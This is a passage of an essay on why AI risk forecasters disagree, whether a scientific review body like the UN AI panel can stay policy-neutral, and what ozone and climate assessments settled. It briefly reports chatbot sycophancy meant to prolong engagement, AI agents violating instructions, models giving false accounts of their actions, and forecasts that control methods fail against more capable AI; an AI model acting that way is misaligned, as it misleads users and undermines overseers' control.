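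Some people object to using a single probability at all. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, one in six is a reasonable answer. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might reasonably say four in six. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance of this kind and proposes reporting both figures. On that view, someone who says 1% and someone who says 20% may partly be answering different questions.

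In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Ezra Karger of the Institute points out in reply that people who debate AI policy already assume the risks are large enough to matter, but rarely say how large. He wants them to state the number so that others can see what they assumed. A range would do this as well as a single figure, and would avoid false precision when there is little evidence.

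### Common ground between rival forecasters

Some of the best-known opponents in the debate have compared their views less formally. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. In July, authors from both sides attended a two-day workshop where participants tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised that they could not find any.

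Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a joint statement, which the others revised until it represented their views. They used "strong AGI" for artificial general intelligence that could do virtually everything people can, at least as well, and faster and more cheaply. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agreed on 11 points:

1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology that spreads fairly gradually.
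2. Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade.
3. AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
4. AI may still fail at mundane tasks in 2029, such as booking a flight, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend.
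7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
8. Developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should check them.
9. Governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret and rapid leap in AI capabilities would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

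The eighth and ninth points are the most useful to a legislator. They resemble the process rules that Casper and colleagues wanted, and here people with opposed forecasts accept them for different reasons. Those who expect AI to become superintelligent soon think the public needs warning, while those who don't expect this think audits and official expertise will still help with more ordinary harms.

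But nobody had to give up a long-term forecast to sign the statement. The three *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought other methods of control would help to manage AI if nobody solved alignment, but the *AI 2027* authors expected those methods to fail once AI became much more capable than people.

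The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, set out the remaining dispute in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It rejected six of its opponents' claims, including that advanced AI would spread slowly and that society could set "speculative" risks aside. Narayanan and Kapoor say on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that a middle ground is elusive because people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding another.

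People find common ground more easily when the terms are broad. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that humanity needs a way to live alongside AI that leaves people with real control over their lives, and needs enough stability between rival powers to achieve this. Supporters of a halt and supporters of rapid development could both agree with that and still propose opposite policies.

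The failure to find near-term disagreements is also a problem, because if both camps expect much the same from the next few years, events in those years will not show which is right about the longer term. The authors recognised this and said they were working on measurements that might distinguish their two futures earlier.

### A crux in numbers

Whether a good measurement brings two people closer together can depend on what it shows. Suppose a worried person puts the chance of some serious harm at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. Researchers are about to test whether an AI model has a dangerous ability.

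The worried person thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would raise their estimate of the harm from 20% to 30%, and a no would lower it to 5%. These figures are consistent, because 60% of 30 plus 40% of 5 is 20. The sceptic thinks there is only a 10% chance of a yes. A yes would raise their estimate from 1% to 5.5%, and a no would lower it to 0.5%, which is consistent in the same way.

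| | Before the test | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap | 19 points | 24.5 points | 4.5 points |

If the answer is yes, both people trust the test and change their minds in the same direction, yet they end up further apart. Before the test, each would still expect the gap to shrink on average, to 16.5 points by the worried person's odds and 6.5 by the sceptic's.

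In the 2023 project, "Blake", a sceptic, initially put the risk at 0.2%, while "Yael", a concerned participant, put it at 22.9%. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap from 22.7 points to 30.3. If METR did not find them by the end of 2030, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Most of the expected agreement therefore came from the possibility that a danger would not appear, which would reassure the concerned side.

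Comparing ratios gives a different result. In the table, the worried person's estimate starts at 20 times the sceptic's and falls to about five and a half times after a yes. The sceptic has learned more because the result surprised them more. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly used a logarithmic scale because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

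For a policymaker, the size of the gap may not matter much. Suppose both people would support licensing AI developers if the risk were above 5%. They disagree about licensing before the test, but if the result is yes they both support it, and if it is no neither does. The test settles the policy question even when it widens the gap, as long as they share a threshold.

Finding such tests requires conditional forecasts, in which people estimate what they would believe if something else turned out to be true. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional forecasts as a remaining challenge. If AI becomes good at them, researchers could search through thousands of possible cruxes instead of the 250 that people thought of in 2023.

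### The same odds, different policies

People often disagree about how large a risk must be to justify acting on it. Imagine two officials who agree that a licensing scheme would cut the chance of a harm from 2% to 1%, and who agree on what the scheme would cost. The first thinks the harm would be 200 times as bad as that cost, and the second thinks 50 times. Removing one percentage point of risk is then worth twice the cost to the first official and half the cost to the second. The first should vote for the scheme and the second against it, and more evidence about the odds would not settle their disagreement.

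Economists' predictions about policies also don't fully determine which ones they support. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists what six policies would do to growth and to the share of adults in the labour force, and whether they supported each policy. The economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise labour-force participation the most, but only 13.7% supported it. They expected more generous unemployment insurance to have no effect on either measure, and 62.3% supported it. They evidently cared about other things, which for some included the stability that insurance gives society.

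People can also disagree about the odds of a catastrophe and still agree on policy, which gives more reason for hope. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Two people who shared that view but held those different estimates would have no practical need to settle their disagreement about the odds.

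CFG's *AI preparedness* looks for policies with this advantage by testing options for Europe against five scenarios, including dominance of AI by a few big companies, an arms race between the United States and China, and international cooperation. It identifies 20 options that perform well in all five. Governments could adopt these while their advisers still disagree about which scenario is coming, though a policy that suits every scenario may be too mild for the worst one.

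### Did the rise in capabilities bring people together?

If people disagreed about AI mainly because they lacked evidence about what it could do, their views should have moved closer together over the past two years. According to METR, in March 2025 the best AI models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person around an hour. By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

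The Institute's panel gives a partial answer, because it put the same question to many of the same people in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages:

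| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Gap from experts, 2025 | Gap from experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | – | – |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, mostly because the superforecasters raised their estimates faster. This is the best evidence here that informed people can move closer to agreement as the evidence changes. The public's estimates hardly moved, so the gap between the public and the experts widened. The averages also obscure large shifts in opposite directions, with 15% of participants raising their estimates by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one. The question was about AI's importance rather than its dangers, and the survey ended before the latest increase in capabilities.

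Agreement did not make the forecasters right. The panel also predicted how long a task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. All three groups' medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that could already complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The *AI 2027* forecasters moved in the other direction for a time. Between April and November 2025, they pushed their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later, citing recent events and improvements to their forecasting model. This brought them slightly closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, but the two sides were still decades apart.

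Better evidence on AI capabilities has limited power to settle disagreement, partly because people disagree about what those capabilities will do. Karger and colleagues asked economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what would happen to the economy in each case. They differed widely about the pace. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Yet disagreement about the pace accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in their forecasts of growth in 2030. Disagreement about the effects of a given amount of progress accounted for 16.1%, and nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

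This happened partly because the economists did not expect the pace of AI progress to matter enormously. Their median forecast was 2.0% annual growth with slow progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. The calculation assumes that they understood the three scenarios in much the same way, and the researchers had to drop some inconsistent answers. It also applies only to the economy, whereas the panel's estimates of catastrophe by 2100 differed fivefold depending on the pace. But on jobs and growth, a review body would probably do more good by studying how companies and workers respond to AI than by reporting AI's latest test scores.

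These surveys cannot show whether views on policy converged, because none compared the same people's answers to the same policy questions before and after capabilities rose. Forecasters on the panel did interpret one event differently. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model, some took it as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that governments would soon restrict a release. Others thought governments would have less need to act because the company had already restrained itself.

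## Can a scientific body be neutral about policy?

A policy-neutral review body is supposed to report how likely a danger is and leave the choice of policy to governments. This assumes experts can judge the evidence without relying on their own moral or political values, a standard philosophers call the value-free ideal. Most philosophers who write about the subject now reject it, though defences still appear regularly.

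There are good reasons to want a scientific body to be neutral about policy. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should choose a society's goals, not a handful of experts. Experts whose values shape their findings take over part of that choice, and the 40 members of the UN panel are unelected. According to Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, philosophers who had seen the brutal cultural differences of the 1930s and 1940s wanted scientific claims to be justified by reason and evidence alone.

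Defenders of the ideal accept that values help scientists choose which problems to study, rule out cruel experiments and decide what to do with the results. For example, a government may ask for research on AI and children because it cares about children. The dispute is over whether values should also influence how scientists get from the question to the answer.

### How sure is sure enough?

Scientists never have complete proof, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking a drug for a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should want much stronger evidence than someone checking belt buckles for defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before they detonated the first atomic bomb,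 that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. They could use physics to help estimate the probability, but not to decide what probability was low enough.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk". Suppose a review body has to decide whether to state that a new AI model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and its experts think there is a 10% chance that it can. A false alarm could hamper useful research, and a miss could leave governments unprepared for an attack.

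Call the probability *p*, the cost of a false alarm *F* and the cost of a miss *M*. Experts who assert the danger will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of asserting it is (1 − *p*) × *F*. The expected cost of staying silent is *p* × *M*. Asserting the danger is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Someone who thinks a miss is 50 times worse than a false alarm has a threshold of 1/51, or about 2%. Someone who thinks it is only 4 times worse has a threshold of 1/5, or 20%. With the cost of a false alarm set at 1, their calculations at a probability of 10% look like this:

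| How bad is a miss? | Expected cost of asserting the danger | Expected cost of staying silent | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times worse than a false alarm | 0.9 | 5 | Assert it |
| 4 times worse than a false alarm | 0.9 | 0.4 | Stay silent |

Both people have read the same studies and accept the same 10% probability. More research might not help them agree, because neither would change their choice at any probability from 2% to 20%.

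The calculation simplifies real life by assuming that a correct statement does no harm, that governments act on what they read, and that the experts can only assert the danger or say nothing. Rudner's critics mostly attack the last assumption.

### Three readings of the same slides

Rudner was writing about the moment when a scientist accepts or rejects a claim. In 2000, Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Its main example was a study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, published in 1978. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave dioxin to rats for two years and then looked for tumours on slides of their livers. Regulators relied heavily on the results.

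A pathologist re-examined the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations produced different tumour counts from the same slides. The seven pathologists disagreed, so they voted and counted four votes out of seven as a consensus. Maine relaxed its regulation after their evaluation.

A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than a colleague who treats them all as cancer. Wrongly calling the growths harmless puts the public at risk, while wrongly calling them cancer makes industry pay for needless rules. Researchers usually guard against bias by hiding which animals received which dose. That could not fully work in the dioxin study because livers from the two higher-dose groups, where most of the borderline cases were found, showed other signs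 of poisoning.

A larger study would have reduced both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. With 50 rats in each group, the researchers could not have detected one extra case of cancer per hundred rats. When they found no effect at the lowest dose, they could not tell whether the dose was safe or the study was too small to detect the harm.

Douglas agreed with Hempel that a value can never be evidence that a growth is cancerous. In her view, values matter only because scientists have to decide which mistake they would rather risk when the evidence is unclear.

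Researchers who test AI models also have to judge borderline cases, such as whether to record a model's false account of what it did as an attempt to deceive or an ordinary error. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. A review body that relies on the published results therefore also relies on the companies' choices about which errors to risk, perhaps without knowing what those choices were.

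### Could experts just report the odds?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists should state probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting claims, and let other people decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for a vet to give to a monkey but not for a doctor to give to a child. If a scientist simply declares the batch safe or unsafe, either the vet or the doctor gets bad advice, but both can use a probability.

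In the pathogen example, the experts could report the 10% probability and add that the danger is worth asserting if missing a real danger is more than nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. Readers could then use their own values to judge whether it is.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 10% has accepted the claim that it is 10%, and must have judged the evidence for that claim strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept claims about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that they might be fatal. He also noted that books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their probabilities.

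Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, strengthens Rudner's argument by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. A scientist can believe something without announcing it, but advice to a government has to take a form the government can use. The IPCC, for example, calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66%. An expert whose estimate runs from 60% to 75% has to decide whether to use the word, and could reasonably consider whether wrongly using it or wrongly withholding it would do more harm.

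Betz offers a more flexible defence than Jeffrey's. Experts who have no reliable probability can report a range, repeat the calculation under several assumptions, or make their conclusion conditional on an assumption they cannot defend. In the dioxin case, the experts could have given results for both a strict and a lenient reading of the slides. Betz's model is the IPCC's guidance to its authors. As he interprets it, experts who cannot agree on a probability should try to give a range or, failing that, an order of magnitude.

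Douglas answered this too, in a 2009 passage that Betz quotes. She wrote that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that deciding this error is too small to matter is a moral judgement. Betz replies that scientists can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. He compares the remaining doubts to doubts about whether the external world exists.

Experts can avoid value judgements on some claims by weakening them until they are beyond reasonable doubt. For example, they can report that a model scored between 60% and 80% on a test. But it is also beyond reasonable doubt that AI may or may not help terrorists, and that doesn't help a minister decide anything. To be useful, experts have to stop weakening a claim at some point, and where they stop depends partly on how much they mind being wrong. Betz takes seriously the worry that policymakers may ignore very cautious advice,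 though he says critics have not supported it with detailed evidence.

Cautious wording can also favour one side. When experts write that they do not understand a risk well, a government that wants proof before it acts may take this as a reason to wait.

Other philosophers doubt that Betz's example, the IPCC, supports his argument. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that even IPCC authors have to "translate" their claims. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue more generally that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. They were replying to Brian MacGillivray's defense of the value-free ideal for risk assessment.

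Jeffrey and Betz still show how a review body can considerably reduce the influence of its own values. A panel that reports "between 5% and 20%, depending on how we count borderline cases" leaves the reader much more to judge than one that announces a danger or denies it. The hardest values to remove are those that other people introduced before the panel started work, when they chose the tests and categories.

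### When more research prolongs a dispute

Inductive risk concerns one claim at a time. Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, was more worried about disputes with many sound findings to choose from. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), he argued that nature is so complex, and scientific disciplines so varied, that each side in a political dispute can usually find good research to support its position.

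The scientists may disagree by discipline. In the controversy over genetically modified crops, ecologists tended to worry about how the plants might affect ecosystems, while molecular biologists were more confident that they understood the altered genes. Neither group had to do bad science to reach its view. More research can even increase uncertainty. The US government spent years studying Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as a place to bury nuclear waste, and its estimates of how quickly water moved through the rock became less certain as it took more measurements.

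Sarewitz concluded that people should first bring their conflicting values into the open and deal with them politically, and that science would be more useful once they had agreed on their goals.

This kind of dispute can easily arise over AI policy. A politician who fears unemployment can cite the American data on young workers, an opponent can cite the Danish data, and both can quote the research accurately. Computer scientists who test models learn what AI could do, while economists who study companies may find that little of it has happened yet. A review body can put all this research in one document, but both politicians will still be able to quote the parts that support them.

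Sarewitz's advice is hard to follow when people do not know what there is to disagree about. Parents and technology companies could hardly have argued about sexual deepfakes of schoolchildren before someone found out that they existed. Also, some political disputes do not begin with a conflict of values.

### Brokers and mapmakers

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished two kinds of dispute in *The Honest Broker* (2007). People in a building with a tornado approaching all want to survive, so information about the tornado's path will largely settle what they do. People who disagree about abortion are unlikely to be reconciled by more information. AI policy includes both kinds of dispute. Everyone except would-be attackers wants a newly discovered flaw in hospital software fixed, but the dispute over publishing model weights is closer to the one over abortion.

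Pielke also described four roles that scientists can take. Imagine an official who is worried about children using chatbots:

- A "pure scientist" publishes research on chatbots and takes no interest in the official's problem.
- A "science arbiter" answers the official's factual questions, such as how many children ask chatbots for advice about their mental health.
- An "issue advocate" argues for one policy, such as an age limit.
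- An "honest broker" sets out several policies, such as age limits, safer design and leaving the matter to parents, and explains what each would probably do.

Pielke thought all four roles had a place in a democracy. He objected to "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists promote a policy while claiming only to report the science.

The obvious role for a review body that wants to be useful without choosing a policy is the honest broker, who lists the options. But no list is complete, and whoever writes it decides which policies governments will consider. Pielke thought a committee with diverse views could write the list better than one expert could. A committee would help, but if all its members think AI needs new rules, they might still overlook the option of adding none.

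Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who had co-chaired the IPCC's working group on reducing emissions, and Martin Kowarsch, a philosopher, made a more ambitious proposal in *Cartography of pathways* (2015). They argued that politicians can't simply choose the goals and leave experts to find the means, because people often revise their goals when they learn what the means involve. A government might plan to limit global warming by growing crops for fuel, discover that this would raise food prices, and reconsider its target. Edenhofer and Kowarsch wanted assessors to map several policy paths, including the side effects of each and the values that would lead someone to choose it. Politicians would then choose among the paths.

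On this approach, experts discuss values openly but treat them as conditions. In a report on model weights, they might explain that a government mainly worried about bioterrorism has a reason to restrict the most capable models, while one mainly worried about dependence on foreign companies has a reason to let developers publish them. They might then describe what each government would be giving up. Betz considers conditional advice value-free because experts can say what follows from a value without endorsing it. He notes that Douglas favours the same strategy, so two philosophers who disagree about the value-free ideal would want experts to write much the same report.

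In practice, a review body that sets out policy options needs evidence about what each option would lead to. Such evidence is scarce for AI governance measures, so the body would have to leave much of its assessment blank. If it filled the gaps with guesses, a poorly understood policy could look as well understood as a well-tested one.

### Six sentences from the UN panel

In July 2026 the UN panel described its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". One way to check whether it kept to this is to sort its sentences into findings, framings and recommendations. A finding is a claim that new evidence could overturn even if nobody's goals changed. A framing is a choice of question or of the terms of comparison. A recommendation is a statement of what someone should do, including a statement that an action is "needed".

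| What the panel wrote | Type | How to leave more of the choice to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 | Finding | No change needed |
| "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" | Finding, with a standard of proof built in | Say how often agents violated instructions, and under what conditions |
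| Effects on the labour market are "best framed around tasks, new work creation and job quality" | Framing | Report lost jobs, new jobs and job quality side by side |
| The "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the design of systems | Recommendation | Compare what each kind of rule has achieved |
| "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" | Recommendation | Say how companies responded to such incentives, and at what cost |
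| A UN-based platform for dialogue is "one promising option" | Mild recommendation | Compare the UN with smaller forums on several criteria |

Much of the report consists of findings like the one about computing power. The sentence about guarantees is also true, but it sets a demanding standard for AI. Someone who wanted proof of harm before any restriction could shift the burden of proof to the other side by writing, just as truthfully, that there is no proof AI will escape human control.

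The panel openly called its statement about jobs a framing. It preferred to look at tasks and new work "rather than simple displacement", and noted that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. This may well be the best way to understand an economy over 80 years, but a 50-year-old translator who has just lost her job might reasonably prefer a framing that focuses on displacement. The framing also affected how carefully the panel handled the evidence. The executive summary changes the figure to "over 60%" and the starting date to 1945, and doesn't mention that the data are American.

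Experts can also choose how to frame a number. In its report, the panel estimated that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South had had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* (Johnson, 2026) quotes panel member Sonia Livingstone describing the problem in 11 such countries as "up to one child per classroom". Parents will find the second version much easier to picture, and probably more alarming.

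The panel made its demand for legal incentives in a passage on protecting young people from harmful chatbots. It said there that banning minors from using generative AI at all would conflict with useful applications in education and health care, and would not protect adults. Both points are relevant, but a government could accept them and still want the ban. The panel also went beyond its own evidence, because it could not yet say how well governance measures work and so could hardly know that legal incentives were needed.

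The panel worded its remark about a UN platform more carefully. It was discussing where AI developers, governments and scientists could talk to each other. It described several existing forums, including the AI summits, standards bodies and the OECD, as each "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It then suggested the UN as one promising host for a continuous dialogue that would be open to every country and complement those forums.

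If a government wants every country to take part, the UN is an obvious choice. But some governments think a smaller group of like-minded countries would agree more quickly, so they would not count universal membership as an advantage. The panel judged the options mainly by how permanent and inclusive they were, so the UN was almost certain to do well. As a UN body, the panel should have been especially careful to explain the advantages of the alternatives. In Pielke's terms, it moved from being an honest broker to being a mild advocate.

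### Who is missing from the definition of AI?

A panel that makes no recommendations can still influence policy through its definitions. Salvaggio traced how official definitions of AI have changed. In 2019 the OECD wrote that AI systems pursue "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's 2024 AI Act also left out "human-defined", but described AI as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN panel mentioned neither designers nor objectives. It defined AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and added that modern ones "learn from experience represented by data".

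Salvaggio calls this a "system from nowhere" and argues that it distorts the panel's account of what goes wrong. The panel wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning exaggerated flattery, to prolong conversations and create emotional attachment. Salvaggio says instead that companies trained chatbots in a way that strengthened the tendency, and that executives released them because their business depended on keeping users engaged. His account would lead a legislator to question the company, while the panel's may lead them to look for a way to correct the chatbot. He fears that countries without their own AI researchers will have only the panel's account to rely on.

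Salvaggio exaggerates when he says that the people responsible are effectively absent from the report, because the panel discussed human decisions elsewhere. It said that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It also called AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable", citing evidence that additional training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, which also criticises the panel, acknowledges that it recognised that the outcomes of AI depend on human and institutional choices. Nine days before Salvaggio's article appeared, Livingstone presented the panel's findings at a UN meeting about who is legally responsible when AI causes harm.

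There is also good reason to describe some behaviour as the system's own, because developers do not always intend or foresee what a model will learn to do. Regulators need to know when a behaviour was unintended or unforeseen, and saying that a company "engineered" it can wrongly suggest that the company meant it to happen.

But the panel could have explained this and still named the developers. It might have written that companies trained chatbots on the ratings of people who like to be agreed with, and that this made the chatbots sycophantic. That sentence is as scientific as the panel's and much more informative. It also avoids implying that chatbots flatter people to prolong a conversation, a purpose that is easier to attribute to a company. Salvaggio is right on this point, and the panel could accept the correction without recommending any policy.

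Salvaggio recommends the IPCC as a model because it says plainly that human activity causes global warming. The comparison is limited because people used to dispute whether humans were warming the planet, whereas nobody disputes that companies build AI. The disagreement about AI is over which of the companies' decisions cause which harms, and who should pay for those harms. Research can help trace the causes, but governments and courts have to decide who pays.

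The panel had described the chatbot in one fatal case as "engagement-driven", but the Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, wanted it to go further and blame profit. The foundation argues that a system built to extract engagement from lonely people for the benefit of shareholders will keep harming those people. Researchers could test part of this by comparing chatbots that make more money the longer people use them with chatbots that do not. But treating the profit motive itself as the problem is a framing that many governments would reject, and a panel that adopted it would be no more neutral than one that ignored it.

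### What kind of neutrality is possible?

No review body can keep values out of its report entirely, because its members have to choose their questions, their categories and how sure they want to be. But it can be neutral about policy in a narrower sense, by explaining what several policies would probably do and which values would favour each one, without saying which to choose. All three of the UN panel's recommendations could be rewritten this way.

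For this to be honest, the experts must also disclose the choices they could not avoid. Rudner thought objectivity lay partly in being precise about one's value judgements, and that scientists who ignored those judgements would still make them, but haphazardly. A panel could publish its reasons for choosing a definition, show how its conclusions would change under a stricter standard of proof, and say whose tests it relied on. It must also not treat anyone's wishes as evidence, a rule both Douglas and Betz accept.

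Proponents usually promise more than this. A government could accept every fact in such a report and still reject its framing. But it could at least see which framing choice it objected to, and other governments could judge whether the objection was sound.

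## What did review bodies on climate, ozone and other subjects settle?

Experts have been reviewing the evidence on other disputed subjects since the early 1980s. Robert Watson, a British atmospheric chemist, helped lead four of the biggest reviews. He co-chaired ozone assessments, chaired the IPCC from 1997 to 2002, directed a large assessment of agriculture and later chaired IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity. Governments acted on the ozone findings and almost eliminated the chemicals that deplete ozone. The agricultural assessment lost the support of biotechnology companies, and the United States, Canada and Australia declined to endorse all of it. Watson helped lead both, so leadership probably does not explain the difference.

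### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers objected that this was only a theory. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but European governments, several with large domestic producers, resisted deep cuts well into the 1980s.

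At first several countries produced their own reviews of ozone science, so each side could quote the one it preferred. In 1985 the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO), NASA and other agencies brought about 150 scientists together to write a single assessment. The same year, British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted.

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Measurements from research aircraft soon tied the hole to chlorine from CFCs. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, and in 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out.

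The negotiators handled the evidence dilemma by starting with a limited rule and promising to reconsider it at least every four years in the light of new expert assessments. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes these assessments as direct scientific input to the treaty process. A separate panel on technology and economics told governments which uses of CFCs industry could replace, and how soon. This advice mattered because many later arguments were about whether a farmer or a refrigerator company could manage without a particular chemical.

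Every country has now ratified the treaty. In November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat told a meeting of the treaty's members that they had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. According to the 2022 assessment, summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue.

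The assessments also help people interpret confusing evidence. WMO (2026) reported in its September bulletin that the 2025 ozone hole was among the smallest in recent decades, with peak ozone loss more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. A year later the hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Someone could have claimed that the problem was solved after the first hole, or that the treaty had failed after the second. Scientists with 40 years of measurements could explain that the hole varies from year to year and that the long-term recovery is on track.

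But the experts could not settle who should pay. China and India joined only after richer countries agreed to create a fund to help poorer ones comply. Governments are still bargaining over this fund, and in November their talks ran past midnight before they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029.

The assessments have not ended every argument about the chemicals themselves, either. The treaty lets companies use ozone-depleting substances as ingredients for other products, and the 2022 assessment found that more of these were escaping than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that such emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Scientists have also found that the emissions countries report of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, do not match the amount in the air. Governments responded in November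 by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis, but they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

### Climate change

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme established the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its 195 member governments commission its reports, and hundreds of unpaid scientists write them. One working group covers the physical science, a second covers the effects of climate change and how people can adapt, and a third covers ways to reduce emissions.

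The IPCC was not policy-neutral at first. Its original mandate included making recommendations and suggesting elements for a possible climate convention, according to *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025). In 1990 the UN gave the job of working out a policy response to a separate negotiating committee, and the IPCC became its scientific adviser. The committee produced the UN climate convention in 1992. Hughes and colleagues treat the convention as a measure of the IPCC's success, though they accept that the IPCC may not have been the main reason for it.

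The IPCC's clearest achievement is on whether people are warming the planet. McSweeney (2021), in *IPCC*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, compared the wording of its six main reports:

| Year | What the IPCC concluded about human influence |
|---|---|
| 1990 | By adding greenhouse gases, humans are "capable of raising" the average temperature |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" on climate |
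| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the past 50 years' warming (at least 66% probability) |
| 2007 | They "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century (at least 90%) |
| 2013 | Human influence is "extremely likely" to have been the dominant cause (at least 95%) |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land |

Luxembourg's delegates proposed the word "unequivocal" in 2021. Delegates from Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed it but accepted a compromise that kept it. Saudi Arabia sells more oil than almost any other country, so its agreement is good evidence that a review body can settle a fact that some of its members would rather leave open.

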